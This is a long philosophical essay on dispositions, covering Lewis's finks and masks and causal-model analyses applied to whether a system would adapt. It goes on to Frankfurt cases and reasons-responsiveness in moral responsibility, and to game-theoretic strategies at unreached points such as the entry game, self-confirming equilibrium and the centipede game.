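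This handles both kinds of fink. The dead wire has no free electrons to serve as a basis until a conductor touches it, so it lacks the disposition. The live wire on the reverse cycle has that basis now and would conduct if it kept it, so it has the disposition, even though the reverse cycle would in fact remove the basis. "If a conductor touched the wire, it would lose B" and "if a conductor touched the wire and it kept B, it would conduct" can both be true, because the second describes a more remote possibility.

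Lewis also requires B to include all of the thing's own properties that help cause the response. Otherwise a glass could count as fragile because it has half of what it needs to break and would gain the other half when struck.

The basis has to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie's. Willie is weak and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis denies that a disposition of Willie's own makes him dangerous to bother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, because its basis is in the brother.

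Lewis rejects the requirement that nothing inside the thing changes during the test, because a glass that did not bend, compress or vibrate at all would never break. This matters even more for agents, since learning changes what is inside the learner. A mouse whose brain stayed exactly as it was would never find out that the cheese had moved. Applying Lewis's analysis to adaptation therefore requires holding fixed whatever enables the system to learn, while letting its memories and policy change.

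Masks remain a problem for Lewis's analysis. A packed cup keeps its brittle structure when struck but does not break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is not disposed to break. Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more carefully. For example, a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without its antidote. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a tension in this reply. If the packed cup is disposed to break only when struck without its packing, then its dispositions differ from those of an unpacked duplicate, and Lewis denied that the sorcerer's glass differs from its duplicates in this way.

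Schlosser's *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* adds a condition to exclude interference. Schlosser considers what would happen if the stimulus, the basis and the response depended on one another only because the stimulus and the basis together produce the response. In that situation, no sorcerer protects the glass and no hater of styrofoam responds to the sound. But Schlosser also allows the response to depend on background conditions, so someone still has to decide whether packing that never comes off is interference or part of the background.

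### Interventions in place of the conditional

*A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter and Fischer, 2019) replaces the single counterfactual with a causal model. A *causal Bayes net* consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. In this analysis, things of a certain kind have a disposition if an accurate model has at least one context in which intervening to produce the stimulus makes the response more likely. A context is a set of other variables that the experimenter also fixes by intervention.

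For the glass cup, let D be whether someone drops it, S whether it has packing inside, and B whether it breaks. The cup is fragile if

P(B = 1 | do(D = 1, S = 0)) > P(B = 1 | do(S = 0)),

where "do" marks values that an experimenter sets. Suppose an unpacked cup breaks with probability 0.8 when someone drops it and 0.02 otherwise, while a packed cup breaks with probability 0.02 either way. In the packed context, dropping the cup makes no difference. In the unpacked context it does, and one such context is enough. The cup is therefore fragile even with its packing in, and nobody has to list every possible mask in advance.

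Mimics are harder for this analysis. The analysis correctly excludes a concrete block that someone happens to hit with a sledgehammer just as it lands, because dropping the block does not make it more likely to break in any context. But the hater of styrofoam acts because something strikes the dish. Unless the experimenter holds the hater's behavior fixed, striking the dish makes it more likely to break, so styrofoam counts as fragile. Gebharter and Fischer accept this result and call the hater an enabler of a real disposition. They also accept that the dead wire was conductive all along and only needed an electro-fink to show it.

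These verdicts follow from requiring only one favourable context. That makes it hard to miss a disposition that something is hiding. It also means that a thing can have a disposition because something else would intervene and produce most of the effect.

### Three imaginary cases of adaptation

None of these analyses was devised to define agents, but one can apply them to the would-adapt disposition with a few made-up cases.

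The first is a greenhouse controller that follows a fixed rule of opening a vent whenever the air gets too hot. A separate box monitors the vent and would install a learning program in the controller if opening the vent ever began to warm the greenhouse. The controller would then learn to close the vent. The box is a fink, because it would turn a fixed device into an adaptive one only when the surroundings changed.

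In another greenhouse, the controller cannot learn, but it can receive new rules by radio. A remote operator watches the temperature and would send a better rule if the vent began to have the opposite effect. The operator is a mimic because the controller's policy would change to suit its new effects, but the operator would have worked out the change.

The third case is a rat that quickly learns which of two levers gives food. The experimenter has to lift the rat out of its cage to swap the levers, and handling makes it freeze for the rest of the session. It can learn, but the fear masks its ability.

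| Imaginary case | Simple conditional analysis | Lewis's analysis | Causal Bayes net analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that would receive a learning program | Disposed to adapt | Not disposed | Disposed |
| Controller with a remote operator | Disposed | Disposed, unless adapting means working out the new policy itself | Disposed |
| Rat that freezes after handling | Not disposed | Not disposed, unless the stimulus excludes handling | Disposed |

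In Lewis's analysis, the first controller lacks the disposition because it does not yet have the learning program. It has a socket through which the box would install the program, but the socket is only part of what the controller needs. This verdict depends on the box being separate from the controller. If the manufacturer had put the box and the program inside the controller's casing, and we counted everything in the casing as part of the controller, the controller would have a complete basis for adapting from the start.

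The radio-controlled device is a less clear case. Its ability to accept new rules is intrinsic, it would keep that ability throughout, and it needs nothing else of its own for its policy to change. Lewis's treatment of the styrofoam dish suggests a way to exclude the device. Fragile things break through a certain direct process, and someone tearing up a dish is not that process. But Lewis adds that some dispositions have no such restriction. HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences and letting other infections in. The would-adapt definition does not mention a process, so it resembles "lethal" more than "fragile". It would exclude the radio-controlled device only if it also required an agent to find the new policy itself.

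The algorithms that Kenton and colleagues propose treat this device differently from the causal Bayes net analysis because they test only for direct influence. If the model includes the operator's messages as variables, the experimenter finds that changing the vent's effects alters the operator's policy for sending messages but not how the controller obeys them, so the operator is identified as the agent. If the model omits the messages, the same experiment would lead the experimenter to identify the controller as the agent.

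The rat raises a different problem, because what prevents it from adapting is inside the rat. A similar problem arises with people who make mistakes in following a rule. Some philosophers say that these people are disposed to follow the rule but that their other dispositions interfere. Handfield and Bird object, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, that some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and belong to the person as much as the supposed disposition does. Choi similarly argues that a glass is not fragile if something built into it would toughen it at the first blow. Other philosophers disagree, and Lewis thought that a single thing could be disposed both to break and not to break.

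Whether the rat is disposed to adapt depends largely on what makes it freeze. If it learns when the experimenter swaps the levers by remote control, then the handling caused the freezing and the rat had the disposition all along. But if a rat froze whenever its actions had unexpected effects, its fear would prevent it from adapting in the very conditions that define the disposition, however gently the levers were changed. Its brain might still have the capacity to learn, but it would be odd to say that the rat was disposed to adapt to new effects.

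### Is a designer like an electro-fink?

The people who make a device often respond to changes that the device itself ignores. A designer who would respond by giving the greenhouse controller a learning program is a fink, like the electro-fink in the wire example, while one who would only send it a new fixed rule is a mimic, like the remote operator.

A designer who would throw the controller away and install another differs from the electro-fink, which changes the existing wire so that the same wire then conducts. The old controller would keep its old rule, so even the simple conditional analysis does not count it as disposed to adapt. Gebharter and Fischer's analysis also excludes it, because the response has to happen to the thing in question. The counterfactual would be true if "the controller" meant whatever device currently runs the vent, but then the controller would adapt only in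 the sense that a different device had taken over that role.

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, though not the thermostat alone, because its designers would have made a different device if its actions had different effects. They reason similarly about programs that learn by trial and error in training and then stop learning. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but they generally don't count the finished program as one.

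Lewis's analysis is compatible with this, because the designers' knowledge and skill are inside the combined system and so can be part of its intrinsic basis for adapting. But the disposition belongs to the combined system, not to the thermostat, just as the brother's disposition is not Willie's own. Kenton and colleagues add that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. That may explain why a thermostat suits its purpose so well, but the thermostat itself may be unable to adapt even if its designers would have adapted.

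The distinction matters in practice when a device's maker can no longer update it. Imagine two identical controllers, one from a company that would update it if the vent's effects changed, and the other from a company that has gone bankrupt. According to Lewis, they have the same dispositions because they are duplicates. If surroundings help to determine dispositions, as Hájek thinks, only the first controller is disposed to adapt. Some dispositions do seem to depend on surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noted that a key can lose its disposition to open a certain door when someone changes the lock, although nothing happens to the key.

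If agency could depend on things outside the system, as the key's disposition does, a bankruptcy could stop a controller from being an agent without changing the controller itself. A rock in a pipe could become an agent if a stonemason were ready to recut it whenever the pipe changed shape. Kenton and colleagues introduced their definition partly to exclude the rock, so Lewis's requirement of an intrinsic basis suits their purpose better, even if other dispositions don't need one.

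An experimenter can check for outside help by cutting the system's connection to its designer or operator and changing the effects of its actions again. A controller that can learn would still adapt, while one that relies on receiving new rules by radio would not. But the separation can itself mask a disposition to adapt. A young animal taken from its mother may stop learning because it is frightened, even if it never needed her help to learn.

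## Must an agent have been able to do otherwise?

Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about whether a person is responsible for their actions when a watching bystander, like the sorcerer with his favourite glass, would interfere only if something were about to go differently. Many accounts of responsible agency require that the person could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this requirement with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice."

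### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, named this requirement the *principle of alternate possibilities* and argued that it is false. In his first examples, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones always carries out his decisions regardless of the consequences, the threat takes no alternatives away from him. If he panics and forgets his decision, he acts only out of fear and is not responsible for the act. In a third case, Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt would hold this Jones just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A defender of the principle can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

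Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. Suppose the act is stealing money from a shop's till. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide to leave the money alone, Black will make him decide to steal it and then do so. Black can tell in advance because Jones's face has always twitched before he chose honestly and never before he chose dishonestly. Frankfurt leaves Black's method open. It could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's nerves, and anyone with a theory of what "could have done otherwise" means can pick a method that ensures Jones could not have.

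Jones decides for his own reasons to steal the money and does so, while Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as much to blame as if Black had stayed at home. Frankfurt argues that taking Black out of the story would not change what Jones did or why he did it. Something that played no part in bringing about an act is a poor excuse for it. When people say they had no choice, we normally take this to explain why they acted. Frankfurt proposes instead that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

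If Frankfurt is right, being unable to do otherwise does not by itself rule out responsibility. This would undermine the last step of a common argument about *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Many philosophers have argued that if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise, and so nobody is responsible for anything.

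Some defenders of the principle answer that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have twitched. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out this reply, which philosophers call the *flicker of freedom*. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, objects that an involuntary twitch is too slight to make anyone responsible. Suppose someone is not responsible because he has no alternatives. Fischer finds it incredible that he could become responsible just because he might have blushed, which would have prompted a neurosurgeon to take over his brain. Fischer admits that this is not a proof, and the philosophers William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace have complained that he simply declares which alternatives count.

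*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) keeps a looser form of the requirement. List holds that a person or an AI system has free will if it acts on beliefs and desires, sometimes has alternatives, and controls its actions through those beliefs and desires. Dennett had suggested that Martin Luther acted freely in refusing to renounce his criticism of the Church, even though he reportedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List replies that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values. The case of Jones is harder, because Black, not Jones's values, would stop Jones from leaving the money. But List requires only that an agent sometimes have alternatives, so Jones would not lose his free will by spending an afternoon with Black nearby. This does not settle whether he is responsible for what he did that afternoon.

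### Control in the process that produced the act

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes two kinds of control by comparing two drivers. The first steers her car right and could have steered it left. The second also steers right, but unknown to her the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right even if she had tried to turn left. Both have *guidance control*, because each guides her car to the right in the normal way. Only the first driver has *regulative control*, the power to make the car go elsewhere. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control, which Jones also has.

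Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a definition of guidance control. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain and criticise it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. Under this definition, people have guidance control of an act if it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A "mechanism" here is roughly the process that produces the act, such as ordinary deliberation, and is unrelated to the mechanism variables in a causal model. The word "own" excludes processes that someone else has planted by hypnosis or brainwashing.

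A process is *receptive* to reasons if it enables the person to recognise them, and *reactive* if it enables the person to choose and act on the reasons they recognise. Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. To check your receptivity, we keep the process fixed and ask what reasons you would have recognised at other prices. If you would have seen a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket at $5 million but not at $6 million, something would be badly wrong with your grasp of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the reasons a person would recognise form an understandable pattern across many possible situations, and that some of them be moral reasons.

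Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same process operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Requiring people always to act on the reasons they recognise would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong out of weakness. Fischer and Ravizza also believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other.

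Jones passes the test because, if the till had had an alarm, his deliberation would have led him to notice it and leave the money alone. Black would then have interfered by replacing Jones's deliberation with a different process, so what happened next would not count against the deliberation.

The distinction between receptivity and reactivity also applies to adaptation. A mouse may keep going right because it has not found out that the cheese has moved, or because it has found out but cannot break its habit. A changed-effect test gives the same result for both mice, although the first needs only better information to adapt.

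Critics have attacked both requirements. Alfred Mele describes Fred, who is so afraid of going outside that he has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would leave if the house were on fire, so he meets the reactivity requirement. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying in, because his fear is strong but not irresistible, though they would not blame him for it. Fischer later became open to Mele's suggestion that a response to something as drastic as a fire should not be enough.

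Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. If his pattern of recognition is regular enough to meet the theory's requirement, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the pattern is too odd, the theory implies that he is not responsible for slapping anyone else either, even when he sees that he should not. Todd and Tognazzini consider adding a requirement that the person can recognise the reason that actually exists. Their example shows that someone can recognise reasons in many possible situations and still be unable to do so in the actual one. Similarly, a system that responds to many changes may still fail to respond to a particular one.

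### Is it the same process?

All these tests keep the process fixed while changing the reasons, so they need a way to tell when the process is the same. Fischer relies on intuition for clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary deliberation and electrical stimulation of the brain. It is less clear whether Fred would be using the same process if he ran from a fire. If panic would drive him out of the door, his response to the fire is little evidence about the process that kept him at home on the day of the wedding.

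Whether a process is responsive also depends on how finely we describe it. If we describe the process that produced the theft as "deliberation", the same process could have occurred in a shop with an alarm, and Jones would have responded to the alarm. If we describe it as "deliberation in the belief that nobody would notice", it could not have occurred once he had seen the alarm, so it is not responsive to alarms. Fischer and Ravizza need the broad description here, but a description that is too broad would treat Fred's panic and his everyday caution as one process.

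Carl Ginet suggested dropping processes and testing the agent "as he actually was", with the dispositions he actually had and not those that Black would have given him. This resembles how Lewis keeps the glass's own structure fixed and ignores what the sorcerer would do to it. Fischer likes the suggestion but doubts that it avoids the difficulty, because we would then have to say which features belong to the agent as he actually was.

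A pair of cases from Fischer and Ravizza raises the same difficulty with an obstacle outside the person's mind. John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza say that he is not responsible for failing to save the child. In another version, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them only if John jumped in. Here they say that John *is* responsible, because they disregard an obstacle that would have appeared only if he had acted differently. Ginet sees no difference between the two cases. John could not have saved the child in either, and it is hard to see why the timing of the sharks' arrival should matter so much.

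### An ability that stays but is blocked

Some philosophers think that Frankfurt's case leaves the principle of alternate possibilities untouched because Jones *could* have done otherwise. G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer held that people are able to do something if and only if they would do it if they chose to. The well-known objection is that a man in a coma might walk if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle, 2010) describes how Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara revived the old view after philosophers found that simple conditionals fail for dispositions too. On the new view, an ability is a disposition, which can exist even when something would stop it from showing. As the view is stated in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017), you have the ability to do something if and only if you are disposed to do it when you try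 to, or when something else properly motivates you.

Jones has such a disposition. He normally leaves money alone when he sees good reason to, and Black has not interfered with him. Jones still had this ability when he decided to steal, whether Black would have masked it or, like a fink, removed it. Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who thinks that responsibility requires alternatives, and that those who are persuaded by them have accepted a bad argument.

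Randolph Clarke identified a drawback of this reply. In *Dispositions, Abilities to Act, and Free Will* (2009), he grants that one kind of capacity to act is a disposition, but argues that this leaves the main points of the dispute about free will unresolved. Whittle independently reached much the same conclusions and explains them by distinguishing *global* from *local* abilities. Suppose Sally can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has the global ability to sing, because she can do it in a wide range of circumstances, but not the local ability to sing in front of her aunt.

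Jones likewise has the global ability to leave money alone but lacks the local ability to do so with Black standing by. Those who think determinism rules out free will can accept that people have global abilities. A man tied to a chair still has the global ability to walk, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. If determinism threatens any ability, it is his ability to act differently in exactly the circumstances he is in. Showing that global abilities are compatible with determinism therefore does not settle whether free will is.

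Responsibility also probably does not depend on the global ability. The man in the chair has that ability, but nobody would blame him for failing to walk over and help someone. If responsibility depends on the local ability instead, Jones should not be responsible, and Frankfurt's counterexample is as strong as before.

Fred's case is another problem for the dispositional account because the obstacle is inside him, as it was with the rat that froze after handling. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn gives drunkenness as an example of an inner state that interferes with a person's capacities. If Fred's fear works the same way, it masks his disposition to go out without removing it. On the dispositional account, he would then be able to attend the wedding. He may have that ability in the global sense, but his fear would still keep him from going.

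### Only the actual causes

Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that actually occurred, but they describe it by what it would do in other situations. Sartorio (2016), in *Causation and Free Will*, tries to avoid such comparisons. She argues that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act and on whatever makes them its causes. These causes can include absences, or things that did not happen. When someone who is not addicted to coffee drinks a cup, one cause is that nobody offered her £100 not to. An addict would have drunk it regardless, so the same absence does not help cause the addict's act. Sartorio therefore explains sensitivity to reasons by what caused the act.

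Sartorio uses this account to explain why Jones acts freely. She compares him with a twin who steals while Black watches with no plan to interfere. The twin steals freely. Black does nothing in either case, so the relevant causes seem to be the same, and Jones must have stolen freely too.

Clarke (2018), in *Free will, causation, and absence*, questions whether the causes are the same. On the usual accounts, the absence of an event causes an outcome if the event would have prevented that outcome. An alarm would have prevented the twin's theft, so its absence helped to cause that theft. But an alarm would not have prevented Jones's theft, because Black would have stepped in. So the absences that are supposed to make Jones sensitive to reasons may not be among the causes of his theft.

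Sartorio has a different test, on which a cause must make a difference in the sense that its absence would not have caused the same effect. In Jones's case, the missing alarm passes if an alarm would not have caused the theft. An alarm would have prompted Black to interfere, and Black's interference would have caused the theft. But Sartorio argues that when someone cancels a threat to an outcome, the threat is not usually a cause of that outcome, so the missing alarm can pass the test. Clarke points out, however, that passing is necessary for being a cause but not sufficient, so whether the missing alarm is a cause of the theft remains open.

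Clarke also uses one of Sartorio's examples against her. A witness to a robbery decides not to call the police, unaware that an accomplice would have cut the phone line at once. Sartorio accepts that the witness's failure to try did not cause the police not to be called. Clarke asks why the absence of an alarm should be any different, since in both cases someone was ready to ensure the same outcome.

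Even if absences can be causes, we can still ask what makes them causes. According to Clarke, an alarm would have stopped the twin because the twin has the capacity to notice alarms and the ability to act on what he notices. If so, the actual causes are causes partly because of what people would do, or because of their powers to do it. Clarke adds that careless people can act freely even though they overlook a good reason to stop. The overlooked reason caused nothing, but their capacity to notice it still seems to be part of their freedom.

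Sartorio (2018) leaves open what makes the causal facts true and allows that an account based on abilities could explain this. Her thesis remains consistent because it always included whatever underlies the actual causes. But this concession gives us less reason to hope that we can understand sensitivity to reasons without facts about other situations. Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, similarly argues that if counterfactuals are not fundamental, actual causes do not seem to be fundamental either.

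### Testing Jones for the would-adapt disposition

An agent can be responsive to reasons without having the would-adapt disposition. Suppose Jones has a lifelong rule of stealing only from tills without alarms. He responds to alarms, but his policy never changes. The difference would show if the shopkeeper began hiding dye packs among the notes, so that thieves' hands were stained and the police soon caught them. Jones's rule does not cover dye, so to cope with it he would have to learn what stealing now leads to and change his policy.

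Suppose that Jones, if left alone, would leave the money once he learned about the dye. With Black in the shop, Jones would learn about the dye and be about to leave the money, but his face would twitch and Black would make him steal it. So "If stealing had different effects, Jones would stop" is false of Jones in those surroundings, even though his deliberation would lead him to stop if it ran its course. An experimenter who watched only Jones and the till would see the same thefts before and after the effects changed, and might conclude that Jones cannot adapt.

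The procedure Kenton and colleagues propose can avoid this mistake if the model includes Black. The experimenter could then set Black's readiness to interfere to zero, again change the effects of stealing, and see Jones's policy respond.

It would be strange to say that Jones stops being an agent when Black enters the shop and becomes one again when Black leaves. A would-adapt definition avoids this result if it attributes the disposition to the process inside Jones, but then it faces Fischer and Ravizza's difficulty of saying which process that is. Turyn notes that people cite dispositions both to explain what has happened and to predict what will happen. The conditional about Jones in his surroundings is still useful for prediction, because a shopkeeper who wants to know whether dye will protect the till has to consider Jones together with Black. But to explain why Jones stole on a day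 when Black did nothing, a judge has to consider how Jones made up his mind.

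## What would a player do at a point the game never reaches?

Black's plan didn't affect what Jones did, because Jones knew nothing about it. But when people can guess how someone would respond to them, that response can affect what they do even if it never happens. Game theorists allow for this by defining a *strategy* as a list of what a player would do at every point where that player might have to move. A strategy is therefore a kind of policy, and it covers points the game never reaches.

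### The entry game

Suppose a town has one bakery, and another baker is deciding whether to open a second. If the new baker (the entrant) opens a shop, the existing bakery (the incumbent) can fight by starting a price war or accommodate by sharing the customers.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant opens, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |
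| Entrant opens, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |

A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant opens a shop and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent's strategy is to fight if the entrant opens a shop, and the entrant stays out. A price war would hurt the incumbent too, but the incumbent loses nothing by having this strategy as long as the entrant stays out.

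Someone who watches the entrant stay out for twenty years never sees how the incumbent responds to entry. The entrant's choice is indirect evidence at best. If the incumbent would fight with probability f, the entrant's average payoff from opening a shop is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f. An entrant who knew f and cared only about these payoffs would stay out only if f was at least one half. But an entrant who wrongly thought f was 0.9 would stay out even if the incumbent was certain to accommodate. The incumbent earns 2 whenever the entrant stays out, so its profits don't show how it would have responded.

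Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, *subgame perfection*, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game, whether or not play reaches it. Once the entrant has opened a shop, fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives it 1, so it would accommodate. An entrant who works this out will open the shop. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) uses a game of the same shape to explain that the threat to fight is not credible if the entrant knows the incumbent's payoffs.

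This method infers what the incumbent would do from what it wants, without observing any response. It also implies that the response would change if its effects changed. If a price war would drive the entrant out and leave the incumbent with a payoff of 1.5, the incumbent would fight. Subgame perfection thus assumes that players have something like the would-adapt disposition. An experimenter testing whether players have that disposition cannot assume it.

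### Beliefs that play never tests

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's beliefs about the others' strategies are exactly right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a weaker condition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, but these beliefs have to be right only about what happens in the course of play. The entrant may believe that the incumbent would fight when it would in fact accommodate. The entrant then stays out, so nothing ever contradicts the belief.

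A Nash equilibrium could also produce the outcome of the entry game. With three players, though, false beliefs can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium allows. Dekel and colleagues describe a game between Ann, Bob and Carol, as we'll call them. Ann either continues or quits, and if she continues, Bob faces the same choice. If both continue, everyone gets 1. If either quits, Carol has to choose left or right without knowing which of them quit. Left gives Ann 3 and Bob nothing, while right gives Bob 3 and Ann nothing.

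Ann will continue if she thinks Carol would go right, and Bob will continue if he thinks Carol would go left. They cannot both be correct. If Carol would go right with probability r, Ann does no better by quitting only if 3(1 − r) ≤ 1, so r must be at least 2/3, and Bob does no better by quitting only if 3r ≤ 1, so r must be at most 1/3. But as long as both continue, Carol never moves, so neither discovers a mistake.

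Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs *superstitions* and show that some last much longer than others. In one of their examples, a peasant can eat a store of seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator takes the whole harvest in wartime and only 1 unit in peacetime, and war and peace are equally likely. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants. An econometrician notices that the high tax raises 4 and the low tax raises 1, and recommends the high tax every year. When the peasant learns of this, planting would leave the peasant with nothing, so the peasant eats the seed and revenue falls to zero.

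The econometrician had data from only one tax policy and overlooked that the peasant would adapt to another. The economist Robert Lucas criticized the economic forecasting of his day for the same mistake. The dictator soon discovers the mistake because the revenue disappears, but a superstition that discourages people from trying something produces no evidence that it is false.

In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other, so it appears from the data that a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and the total benefit per country would be 4 instead of the usual 3. Some departures from normal play do occur in this example, but the countries never both refuse at once,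 which is the departure that would correct the mistake.

Players can correct mistaken beliefs by experimenting. Suppose the entrant thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the incumbent always fights and a 20 per cent chance that it always accommodates. Opening for a year loses 0.6 on average, but if the incumbent accommodates, the entrant can stay and earn 1 in each later year. With T later years, the experiment is worth 0.2T − 0.6 on average, so it is worthwhile if T is more than 3. An entrant who cared only about this year would never try it. According to Fudenberg and Levine, patient players experiment enough to correct their mistakes about what happens one step away from normal play, but superstitions about points two or more steps away can persist.

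An entrant who knows the incumbent's payoffs can work out how the incumbent would respond instead of experimenting to find out. Dekel and colleagues build such knowledge into a narrower version of self-confirming equilibrium, which rules out the entrant's superstition. But they do not let players use this knowledge to predict what someone will do after making an unexpected move, because the move may mean that person's payoffs are not what everyone supposed.

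### What to expect after a surprising move

The *centipede game* shows why surprising moves are a problem. In a short version, Ann and Bob take turns either stopping the game or passing. If Ann stops at once, she gets 1 and Bob gets 0.

| Who stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 |
| Ann, at her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody | 2 | 4 |

*Backward induction* means working out the last move and then reasoning back to the start. Ann would stop at her second turn and take 3 instead of 2. Bob would therefore stop on the turn before and take 2 instead of 1, so Ann stops at her first turn and takes 1 instead of 0.

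Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that play ends in this way if the players' rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta has since proved the theorem in Coq, a program that checks proofs, so the dispute is about what the assumptions mean.

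Ken Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that rational players would not necessarily stick to backward induction after someone had departed from it. Suppose Ann passes at her first turn. By backward induction, Bob should stop because a rational Ann would stop next time, but by the same reasoning a rational Ann would not have passed. If he now thinks that she will pass again with probability p, passing gives him 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average. If p is more than one third, that is better than the 2 he would get by stopping. And if Bob would reason like this, Ann's apparently irrational pass would have been clever, because she could stop after he passed and collect 3.

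Even very slight doubt at the outset creates the problem. If one Ann in a hundred passes every time out of generosity and all the others stop at once, a Bob who sees a pass can be certain that he is playing with the generous Ann, so he should pass too.

Balkenborg and Winter argue in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that backward induction in general requires each player to know that the players will be rational at later points, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob must therefore keep trusting Ann to play rationally next, whatever he thinks of her last move. That attitude is coherent, since anyone can make a mistake, but rationality doesn't seem to require it.

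Aumann's later paper *On the Centipede Game* (1998) avoids this difficulty for that game by assuming only that the players commonly know at the start that they will choose rationally at points that play actually reaches. In the short game, suppose for contradiction that Ann passes. Then Bob's turn comes, and he knows that Ann will stop if her second turn comes, so he stops. Ann knew that he would, so she chose 0 when she could have had 1, which was irrational. So Ann does not pass. This leaves open how Bob would have responded if she had, because under these assumptions his turn never comes.

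*Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of the dispute, lists Robert Stalnaker among those who concluded that the standard models are incomplete. A model can specify everything Ann and Bob do and believe without specifying what Bob would believe if Ann surprised him. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore grants that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets "knowledge" suitably. On the question of what Bob would do, though, Binmore and Stalnaker seem to have the stronger argument, because how Bob would revise his beliefs is a disposition of his own, and games in which Ann stops immediately provide no evidence about it.

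### Asking for the whole strategy

Experimenters can get such evidence with the *strategy method*, in which people state in advance what they will do at each point where they might have to move, and the experimenter carries out whichever instructions turn out to apply. Most experimenters instead let people play move by move and record what they do, which economists call the *direct-response method*. Selten introduced the original version of the strategy method in 1967 (Brandts and Charness, 2011, *The strategy versus the direct-response method*). His subjects played the game until they understood it, then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later researchers have skipped the practice and the discussion.

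Brandts and Charness illustrate the advantage with a game much like the entry game. The first player could take 550 for each player or let the second player choose the payoffs. The second player could then choose 750 for the first player and 375 for themselves, or 400 for each. Only five of the 66 first players handed over the choice, so with direct responses the experimenters would have learned what five second players did, while the strategy method gave them 66 answers.

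People might say they would make one move and then make another when the moment came. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of stated and actual choices. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results. Differences were more common when people had to state only one or two responses than when they had to state many. This tally is rough because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

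The main exception is punishment, which matters for the entry game because fighting an entrant resembles it. In all five studies that allowed the comparison, people punished others or rejected their offers more under direct response than when they decided in advance. In one experiment by Brosig and colleagues, 42 per cent of people paid a small cost to punish a selfish move they had just seen, but none of those deciding in advance chose to. An incumbent might therefore sincerely say it would accommodate a rival and then start a price war in anger.

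People can also be milder in practice than in their plans. In a study by Offerman and colleagues, the experimenters recommended answering any defection with defection. Eight of 30 actual choices then departed from the strategy the person had submitted, usually because someone who had planned to retaliate cooperated instead.

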